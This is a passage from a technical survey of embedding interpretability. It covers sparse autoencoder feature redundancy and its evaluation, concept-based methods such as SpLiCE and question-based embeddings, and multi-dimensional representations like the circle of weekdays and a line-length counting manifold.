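The difference in redundancy is larger. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, the most dominant quarter of features has 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicates per feature as the average. If the four quarters are equal in size, the other three have about 0.79 times the average, so dominant features have roughly twice as many near-duplicates as the rest, on average.

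They compare decoder directions because sparsity already discourages duplicate encoders. Two features with the same encoder are always active together, so merging them reduces the number of active features without changing the reconstruction. Two features with the same decoder direction but different encoders can be active at different times, and the usual training loss does not penalise that. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. For example, an autoencoder might represent colour with several features, each active only in a certain kind of context.

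Their example comes from a TopK autoencoder with about 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the", and another on possessive determiners such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. The two features' encoders have a cosine similarity of 0.21, and their decoder directions 0.74.

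Zhang and Wang tested whether the two directions do the same thing by adding an equal amount of each to the model's activations where neither feature was active. Both directions usually raised the score of the same next token, "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Their effects on the output were also very similar, with a cosine of 0.94. Descriptions based on activating texts would call one feature "the word 'the'" and the other "possessive determiners". Both would be accurate about when the features are active, but neither would show that the features have nearly the same effect. Anyone who removed only the first feature to study that effect would miss part of it.

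This example covers one pair of features and one target token, and directions with a cosine of 0.74 are still 42 degrees apart. Having two features for different kinds of determiner may not be a fault, since a linguist might want both. Zhang and Wang report that 21.5 per cent of feature pairs with similar decoder directions are active at largely separate places. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature is active mostly where the other is too, as one would expect from absorption.

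### One description for many features

A description can also be accurate but fail to distinguish its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, studied 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for earlier research. The experts had used only 235 different labels. About 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 features had the label "plural nouns".

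McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits, or nine to ten yes-or-no questions. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, and the missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

Some of these features do differ. The experts noted that certain "plural nouns" features are active in algebra or in scientific texts, and that others predict words such as "are". The average label has only three words, so it leaves out such details. A drawback of explanation sparsity is that the shorter the labels are, the more features share the same one.

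The usual scores cannot detect this problem. Detection depends only on a feature's description and its activity, so if two features have the same description and are active on the same texts, they must get the same score. The score never tests whether the description fits one feature better than its neighbours. McCann proposes a test that does:

1. Find the features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature in question.
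2. For each of these neighbours, pick one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour.
3. Give a language model the description and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. Count how often the feature's own text gets the higher probability.

If "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, the result is close to 50 per cent, even if the description scores well in detection. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test costs about 32 times as much as detection. McCann hasn't run the test yet.

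The 82 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for a typical autoencoder. The most common labels almost all concern singular and plural forms, so the researchers labelled many closely related features rather than a random sample. The 101 "plural nouns" features also come from 18 different places in the two models, so a reader who knows where a feature is has fewer candidates to choose from, though still between five and six on average. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to overlap even more, but this too is untested.

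### Autoencoders with random parts

If high scores show that an autoencoder has learned the model's real features, an autoencoder with random features should score much lower. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with three restricted versions. In the frozen decoder version, the feature directions are random and stay fixed during training. In the frozen encoder version, random weights determine which inputs activate each feature most, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder version, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

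They trained these on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each autoencoder and then predicted whether each feature would be active on 100 texts, half of which activated it. Fully trained BatchTopK features scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88. The soft-frozen version also came close on other tests:

- In reconstruction, it explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for full training. (These figures are for the JumpReLU design.)
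- In causal editing, researchers swap feature values between inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving the language of its inhabitants unchanged. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is not very random because its features can still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction that training chooses, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The two strictly frozen versions did much worse in reconstruction, at 58 and 60 per cent, and in causal editing, at about 0.6. They came close to full training only in probing, where the task is to identify a known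 concept with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak check on descriptions. A description's score depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines, and in this version the encoder trains freely. The encoder is random in the frozen-encoder version, but there only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show that random features are as understandable as trained ones. However, a good description turns out to be no evidence that a feature's direction is right, because training can produce a clear pattern of activity even when the direction is mostly fixed in advance.

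A further experiment tested reconstruction on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. This task is probably harder than the real one because it has 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions (one for every five), whereas the Gemma autoencoders typically had 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions (one for every fourteen).

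### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) left the autoencoder intact and randomised the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a control version, each token got new random numbers every time it occurred, so the input carried no stable information about words. They trained TopK autoencoders on all these versions and scored 100 features from each autoencoder by fuzzing.

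In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, where the trained versions scored higher. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The examples show why random networks score so well. In an untrained network, one feature is active on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. Others respond to "papers", "small" or "tasks". A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and an autoencoder can recover that. A description such as "active on the word 'tasks'" is then easy to write and accurate. A high score is therefore no evidence that the feature reflects anything the model has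 learned, even when the description is true.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does distinguish trained networks from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is zero for a feature active on only one token and rises as its activity spreads. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it generally stayed lower. A random model's features also became harder to describe as they spread over more tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

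Entropy and description scores together are a better guide to abstraction than entropy alone, because the control had the highest entropy but features that nobody could describe. This suggests comparing description scores only among features that are active on a similar range of tokens, since an average over all features can consist largely of scores for single-word features.

### Replies from defenders of the method

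None of these critics rejects sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones. Zhang and Wang mention Peng and colleagues, who argue that autoencoders are valuable for discovering unknown concepts even if they do worse than supervised methods at finding known ones. Using autoencoders for discovery is reasonable, but it makes the reliability of descriptions more important, because nobody can check an unknown concept against an existing list.

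Other researchers accept the criticism and look for better tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the standard collection of tests, including automated description. When he repeated the description test on one autoencoder with different random seeds, the average score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. He calculates that a difference between two single runs is reliable if it is at least about 0.016. If the same holds for the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, their gap of 0.02 between trained and soft-frozen features is small but probably real.

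However, a repeatable score isn't necessarily useful. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each, and found that the description score did not clearly distinguish between the variants. The most reliable test was a form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Autoencoders scored worse on two other standard tests the longer they trained, and Chanin advises against using those tests.

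*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses the worry about random baselines more directly. It scores how well features of image models match concepts that people have marked in the pictures. These scores fell sharply when untrained autoencoders or random activations replaced the trained ones, while some existing measures barely changed or even rose. At least for images, then, a score can distinguish trained autoencoders from random baselines, which automated description fails to do. But like the comparison of word dimensions with ready-made categories, this method misses clear features that match none of the listed concepts.

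## Dimensions that stand for concepts named in advance

Sparse autoencoder features get their names after training, and a name can turn out to be too broad or to fit many other features equally well. Other methods choose the names first. XM did this for graphs, using seven properties of nodes. For images and texts, the list can contain thousands of ordinary words or questions. Every dimension then has a readable meaning before anyone has looked at the data, but that meaning may not match what the embedding encodes.

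### Writing an image as a sum of words

CLIP's common space for images and texts contains an embedding for a photograph of a dog on a beach and also for the words "dog" and "beach". Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, look for a few words whose embeddings add up to roughly that of the image:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

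Here $z$ is the image's embedding, each column of $C$ is the embedding of one word or phrase, and $w_j$ is the weight of word $j$. This is nearly the formula of NNSE, the sparse word embedding, except that the list of patterns is fixed and needs no training.

The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of images from the web. Bhalla and colleagues leave out sexually explicit captions and remove entries until no two have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In CLIP, cosine similarity averages about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but close to zero between an image and a caption. To correct for this gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding.

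With the penalty $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3, most images have 5 to 20 active concepts. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30, citing research that found people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The penalty determines the number of active concepts, so that number isn't a property of the image. For an adaptation of SpLiCE to video, *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) used a penalty that gave about 42 active concepts on one dataset and 38 on another.

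Describing an embedding as a sum of words makes sense only if CLIP embeds a combination of things as roughly the sum of their separate embeddings. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues put two images in opposite corners of a blank picture and approximated its embedding by a weighted sum of the two images' own embeddings. Both weights came out just under 0.5, as expected, and the cosine between the sum and the real embedding was about 0.76. The sum therefore accounts for $0.76^2$, or 58 per cent, of the embedding's squared length. This makes the method plausible, but a good deal of the embedding remains unexplained even when the correct parts are known.

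SpLiCE's explanations are often informative. For images of curly-coated retrievers, a breed with no entry in the vocabulary, the main concepts are "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". For monarch butterflies in ImageNet, they include "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the butterfly images they checked. In a user study with 20 images, people rated SpLiCE's six strongest concepts as more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two earlier methods. The study used only images that the model classified correctly, so it doesn't show how well the explanations work when the model is wrong.

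### What the words leave out

Bhalla and colleagues used zero-shot classification, in which CLIP assigns an image to the class whose name has the embedding most similar to the image's, to measure the loss in accuracy. The table compares the original embeddings with sums of 20 to 35 concepts.

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
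| VOC 2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

They call this a minor drop, which is fair for the first two datasets, but on VOC 2007 the error rate rises from 8 to 17 per cent, about double. With 512 active concepts, SpLiCE matches CLIP's accuracy or slightly exceeds it. But CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so almost any list of 15,000 varied directions, including random ones, could reproduce every embedding exactly as a sum of at most 512 of them with non-negative weights. The matching accuracy is therefore not evidence that the vocabulary is well chosen.

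By cosine similarity, SpLiCE's sums are often no closer to the original embeddings than sums of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP also encodes meaningless aspects of an image, which words cannot capture. This would explain why classification suffers so little. But some of the missing information is meaningful, because many ImageNet classes are species that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser, and accuracy rose significantly when the researchers added the class names to the vocabulary. Readers therefore can't tell from the reconstruction error alone whether a sum is missing meaningless detail or a concept that has no word in the vocabulary.

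Having two words for one concept causes a different problem. Take "couch" and "sofa", and assume that their embeddings have a cosine of 0.85, so that both stay in the vocabulary. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and no other relevant words, the formula gives these weights for three photographs:

| Cosine with "couch" | Cosine with "sofa" | Weight of "couch" | Weight of "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0 |
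| 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.54 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first and third photographs could show the same piece of furniture from two angles, yet their explanations share no words. In the explanation of the second, the concept looks half as strong because it is split between two words. As with absorption, a dimension's name can be correct whenever the dimension is active, even if we can't use the name to predict when that will be.

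Removing more near-synonyms would reduce this problem but would also remove finer distinctions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which looks for concepts in CLIP's weights, criticises SpLiCE's vocabulary for losing such distinctions. It prefers ConceptNet, a multilingual collection of more than 1.3 million concepts that keeps synonyms. It also finds that CLIP encodes nudity and violence, and points out that nobody can identify and suppress such concepts with a vocabulary that doesn't contain them, such as one cleaned of offensive words.

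### Whether the model uses the named directions

SpLiCE finds the best approximation its vocabulary allows, so it can return a list of words even if the model represents none of them separately. For example, the direction for "poodle" comes from CLIP's text encoder. If "poodle" appears in an explanation, its direction helps approximate the image's embedding, but the image encoder doesn't necessarily detect poodles.

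One way to test a direction is to remove it. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of faces. Accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The two weights therefore carry much of the information about glasses and little about gender. However, the classifier used SpLiCE's version of the embeddings, so the test doesn't show that a program using the original embeddings depends on these directions. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), which uses SpLiCE to study how training alters CLIP's text embeddings, acknowledges that it includes no intervention test.

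Learning the directions before naming them avoids imposing them, but the names may not fit. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP with sparse features and names each feature after the words that activate it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619. One feature is active on images of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly names of cities, so a reader who saw only the words might think it represents cities.

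### Both methods on the same embeddings

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders and SpLiCE to location encoders, which turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. Researchers use these embeddings to predict things like temperature, air quality or the presence of a species. The embeddings are hard to explain because the input is just two numbers, with no picture or text to inspect.

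Betti and colleagues used autoencoders with as many features as the embedding had dimensions, and an average of 20 features were active per location. For SpLiCE, they used the 2,000 most common nouns in captions that a language model had written for satellite images. SpLiCE also requires words and locations to be embedded in a common space. GeoCLIP already had one because its developers had trained it to match CLIP's image embeddings. For the other encoders, Betti and colleagues had to train a text encoder to match captions to locations.

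In the table, the first figure in each pair is for random points on land and the second for places where people have taken photographs. Betti and colleagues did not train an autoencoder for CSP-fMoW.

| Encoder | Training data | Autoencoder: variance explained | SpLiCE: cosine with the original | SpLiCE: active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | Photographs | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 8.2 / 7.8 |
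| SatCLIP | Satellite images | at least 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.46 | 9.1 / 8.7 |
| Climplicit | Climate data | at least 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.30 / 0.36 | 9.1 / 11.3 |
| CSP-fMoW | Satellite images | – | 0.44 / 0.33 | 15.4 / 13.8 |

The autoencoder preserves much more of the embeddings than SpLiCE does. At SpLiCE's best cosine, 0.46, the words account for only about 21 per cent of an embedding's squared length. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, which uses more active features and learned its directions from these same embeddings.

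Zero is a weak benchmark for SpLiCE's reconstruction, which Betti and colleagues consider reasonable because its cosines are well above zero. In GeoCLIP's 512 dimensions, the best eight of 2,000 random directions would each have a cosine of about 0.13 with a given embedding. Combined, they would reach roughly $\sqrt{8} \times 0.13$, or 0.37, which is close to GeoCLIP's actual results. In SatCLIP's 256 dimensions, the best nine would reach about 0.5, more than the real words did. The argument for the words must therefore depend on whether they make sense for the places concerned.

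GeoCLIP's concepts often make sense for the location. Those for Paris are specific, and those for Siberia include "tundra" but also general words unrelated to geography. SatCLIP's concepts describe land cover in broader terms. Climplicit's are partly meaningful for the Sahara but less coherent for Paris and Siberia, and CSP-fMoW's are generally hard to interpret. It is unclear whether these failures are due to the embeddings, the vocabulary or the added text encoder. Climplicit, for example, learned from climate data, and captions of satellite images may lack words for differences in climate.

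The autoencoder's features had no names, so Betti and colleagues interpreted them by looking at images of the places that activated them. For Climplicit, they found features for rainforest in the Amazon basin, deserts in Australia and archaeological sites in the Middle East. Other features were tied to a region but not to a single concept, such as one that was active for both farmland and desert in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. These examples come from the ten features that scored highest on each of two measures, how similar the images are and how close together the places are. Lower-scoring features were often active for unrelated landscapes across the world.

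Some features also responded to visual faults in the satellite images around Greenland. This shows the advantage of learned directions, since a list of common nouns is unlikely to contain a word for a fault nobody knew about. SpLiCE, however, produced its concepts for Paris and the Sahara without anyone looking through images.

### Embeddings made of yes-or-no questions

SpLiCE explains an existing embedding, while *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-Emb, a method for building a new one. Each dimension of a QA-Emb embedding is a language model's answer to a question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A text about a clinical trial of a new diet might get a 1 for "Is it about health?" and a 0 for "Is it about politics?"

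They tested it on brain scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions that might help to predict brain activity, such as whether a sentence describes a physical action. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.116, which was 26 per cent better than an established interpretable model with 985 features and 5 per cent better than BERT, an older language model, but 7 per cent worse than the best embeddings from the more recent LLaMA models. They then used statistical selection to reduce the list to 29 questions, few enough to read in full. For the one participant reported, these questions still did slightly better than the 985 features.

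Choosing questions is harder when the embedding has to work for any text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, object that simply asking a language model for questions produces generic ones, many of which get a "yes" for almost every text. They proceed as follows:

1. Group a large collection of texts into clusters by their ordinary embeddings.
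2. Show a language model texts from one cluster, from neighbouring clusters and from the rest of the collection, and ask for questions whose answer is "yes" only for the first group.
3. Have a language model answer each question for a few more texts. The question's quality is the share of "yes" answers inside the cluster minus the share outside it.
4. Keep the best questions from each cluster, leaving out any that are too similar to one already chosen.

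In their example, "Does it live in water?" would not separate whales and dolphins from sharks, but a question about echolocation would.

The table gives average scores out of 100. Similarity measures correlation with human ratings of text pairs, retrieval measures how high relevant texts rank in a search, and clustering measures agreement with known categories. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.

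| Embedding | Similarity | Retrieval | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.9 | 60.0 | 42.1 |
| OpenAI | 82.3 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| GloVe | 62.7 | 24.7 | 26.4 |
| BM25 | – | 48.0 | – |
| Questions in the style of QA-Emb | 65.2 | 17.0 | 29.0 |
| Questions by Sun and colleagues | 77.6 | 30.3 | 35.5 |

Contrasting the clusters produces clearly better questions. Sun and colleagues describe their embedding's quality as comparable to that of many advanced opaque models. This is reasonable for similarity but not for retrieval, where their embedding scores half as much as OpenAI's and well below BM25. A search often depends on a specific name or number, which few questions written for whole clusters will cover.

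### The cost of answering and of reading

Sun and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-4o-mini 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would take 4.4 billion calls, at 20 questions per call, and cost $244,551. They therefore use the language model only to label a sample of texts, and train a small classifier for each question to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding. This reduces the cost to $41, and the classifiers agree with the language model on 96 per cent of answers.

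Reading the result is also costly. The cosine similarity of two yes-or-no embeddings is

$$\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\, n_B}},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of questions with a "yes" for each text and $n_{AB}$ is the number with a "yes" for both. If one text has 9, the other 16 and they share 6, the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5, and the six shared questions explain what the texts have in common. In practice, two texts in the similarity tests share 449 questions on average. Each dimension is easy to understand, but an explanation of one score is far longer than the 32 concepts that Bhalla and colleagues took as a limit.

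*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) shortens these explanations by arranging questions in four levels, from general to specific. The fourth level has 13,914 questions, the third 3,462 and the second 861. Using the third level instead of the fourth greatly reduces the number of questions to read and only slightly reduces performance. Users can also compute the score with the specific questions but replace each with its more general "parent" in the explanation. This leaves the score unchanged but may make the explanation less accurate. For many pairs of levels, a language model judged that just over two thirds of the specific questions imply their parent, so a "yes" to one of the remaining questions does not guarantee a "yes" to its parent.

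### When the readable version is the embedding

Faithfulness means something different for the two kinds of method. SpLiCE's words are supposed to describe CLIP, so they are unfaithful to the extent that their sum differs from CLIP's embedding. A question-based embedding isn't a description of another embedding. A program that compares texts by their answers really does use those answers, and the formula above accounts for its scores completely. But this says nothing about why AnglE or OpenAI's model considers two texts similar. (Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SpLiCE could also replace CLIP's embeddings, in which case its explanations would be complete in the same way and users would have to accept its lower accuracy.)

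The answers in a question-based embedding can be wrong. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of texts with known answers and found that accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance on "Is the input about math research?". The other texts in that set came from fields such as chemistry and also contained numbers and notation, so the models answered "yes" to most of them. A reader would think that dimension represented mathematics, when it represented something closer to "quantitative".

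The small classifiers add another source of error. If they got 4 per cent of answers wrong on every text, an embedding with 10,000 questions would contain 400 wrong answers, nearly as many as the 449 shared questions that explain an average similarity score. They also bring back some of the opacity the questions were meant to remove, because each classifier computes its answer from an ordinary embedding. The question describes what the classifier learned to predict, but not which properties of the text it relies on. In an example from Oda and colleagues, the classifier answers "yes" to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" for the search query "what level is blood pressure too low".

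Performance can even improve when the answers become less credible. Each classifier estimates the probability of a "yes", and the embedding contains a 1 if this exceeds a threshold. Oda and colleagues got the best results on all three of their tasks with a threshold of about 0.3, so the best embeddings contain a 1 for many questions where the estimated probability of a "yes" is below one half. They warn that people may disagree with the answers if the threshold is too low. Raising it makes the answers more credible and the explanations shorter, but worsens performance.

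## Concepts that occupy several dimensions at once

Explaining an embedding one dimension or feature at a time assumes that a concept can have its own direction. Some concepts may instead need two or more dimensions together, in which case explaining each dimension separately uses the wrong unit. The best-known example is the days of the week, whose representations lie in order around a circle in several language models.

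### The circle of days

Put day $k$ at $(\cos 2\pi k/7,\ \sin 2\pi k/7)$, with Monday as day 0:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

"Near Monday" is an accurate label for the first coordinate, but this coordinate doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, since both have the value 0.62. The second coordinate has a different value for every day, but neighbouring days don't always have the closest values. Monday's value is closer to Thursday's and Friday's than to Tuesday's. Both coordinates are needed to identify each day and keep neighbouring days together.

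There is also no good reason to prefer these two axes. Turning the plane would give a coordinate for "near Wednesday" instead. Sparsity picked out the readable axes of the four-node graph, but here the sum of absolute values changes by less than 1 per cent however far we turn the plane. Orthogonality doesn't help either, because the two coordinates are uncorrelated at every angle.

Calculating with days also takes both coordinates. Moving two days forward is a rotation by $4\pi/7$, which gives a new first coordinate of

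$$x' = -0.22\,x - 0.97\,y.$$

For Tuesday this is −0.90, the value for Thursday. For Sunday, which starts from the same $x$, it is 0.62, the value for Tuesday.

Seven separate features, one for each day, would be sparse and easy to name. But if their directions are at right angles, the dot product of any two different days is zero, so the dot products don't show the order of the week. On the circle, the dot product is 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

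### When a representation cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a concept really needs several dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions:

- The groups are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
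- The groups do not occur together, as when each breed of dog has its own dimension and a text mentions one breed at a time.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the least information that the two groups share under any rotation, and it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest fraction of inputs whose projections onto a single direction fall close to zero after a shift.

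The ideal circle does well on both measures. Identifying one of seven equally likely days takes 2.81 bits, and the two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information however the circle is rotated. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29 per cent. If each day had its own dimension, every dimension would be zero on six of the seven days, and the index would be at least 86 per cent.

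### How the circles were found

The search makes use of a weakness of sparse autoencoders. Reconstructing a point on a circle from two axes usually takes two active features, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues therefore expected an autoencoder to learn many directions around the circle, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar directions. They proceeded as follows:

1. Group the autoencoder's directions by cosine similarity.
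2. Reconstruct the activations using only the features in one group.
3. Plot the results along their main directions of variation, and look for shapes by eye or with the two indices.

Researchers found circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found circles for the days and months. The circles usually appear in the second and third directions of variation because the first reflects how strongly the concept is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

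When they ranked 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of the two indices, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. They had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking mainly shows that the indices agree with human judgement.

### Testing whether models use the circle

A circle in the activations might play no part in the model's calculations. Engels and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", using 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so finding a circle is no evidence that the model can calculate with it.

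For the two larger models, they fitted a plane in which the activation for the day or month named in the prompt lies on a circle. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day or month and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The position on the circle is therefore enough to determine which day or month the model starts from, though other parts of the activation may normally contribute too.

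They also tried points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, which neither coordinate gives on its own.

They subtracted the score of the substituted answer from that of the original answer, so lower is better. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane they had found by grouping autoencoder features worked nearly as well as the fitted one, averaging −2.01 compared with −2.58. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane averaged −2.32, but the fitted plane averaged 0.03.

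When the name of a day followed "very early on" or "very late on", Mistral's activation moved towards the previous or the next day, respectively. The model can therefore represent times between the seven days on the circle, as well as the days themselves.

### Counting characters along a curve

The choice between many features and one shape is clearer on a longer scale. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. If a line holds 50 characters and 42 are used, " tin" fits but " aluminum" does not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters itself.

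A dictionary of 10 million sparse features contains ten that track the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Usually two are active at once, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between these averages, which form a twisting curve (a "manifold" in the paper's title). The ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Removing the six-dimensional subspace worsened the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its other predictions. Replacing the average for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

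A single direction appears almost sufficient at first, because a linear formula predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model needs more:

- Equal steps along one direction would make the contribution for 150 characters 150 times as long as the contribution for one. A curve can keep the counts apart at similar lengths.
- The model has to compare the count with the line width. If each were a single number, their product would simply grow with the count and would not peak near the limit. With several dimensions, the model can rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other, and their dot product is then largest just before the line is full.

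Parts of the model perform a rotation that brings the directions for count and width closer together. The cosine similarity between these directions is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and reaches nearly 1 afterwards.

### The price of describing a curve in pieces

Gurnee and colleagues hold that the ten features and the curve both describe the count completely, apart from reconstruction error. But they say that describing the curve in pieces imposes a "complexity tax", because the reader has to follow many features and their interactions. If the line width also had ten features, the reader would have up to 100 pairs to consider, whereas a single rotation could summarise them all.

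The features were still essential for finding the curve. The researchers had first tried to do without them, and failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. Even with the features, they found dozens that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and couldn't tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the features on texts with known line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which studies the same task in publicly available models, also reports that automated descriptions often miss what single features do in counting.

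Describing the curve takes a lot of a researcher's time, and it is straightforward only for a known quantity that varies continuously, such as a count. Gurnee and colleagues used only features for the parts of the task that depended on the meaning of words.

### Grouping features after training

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder and found that reconstructing concepts like days, colours and temperature took many more features than the number of dimensions each concept occupies. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders used some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

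They argue that the similarity between directions is a poor guide to which features belong together. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) together reproduce the whole circle of days of the week, but their cosine similarity is zero. Engels and colleagues' method can still work if an autoencoder learns all seven day directions, because neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and the method can link them in a chain.

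Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. Features that jointly represent a concept tend to be active together, while features for different parts of it, such as Monday and Thursday, tend not to be. They estimate both kinds of relationship with the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which corrects for how often each feature is active. In a small test with three features for each of three concepts, this method separated the concepts much better than grouping features by similarity of direction. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the pattern less clear.

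### Making the subspace the unit

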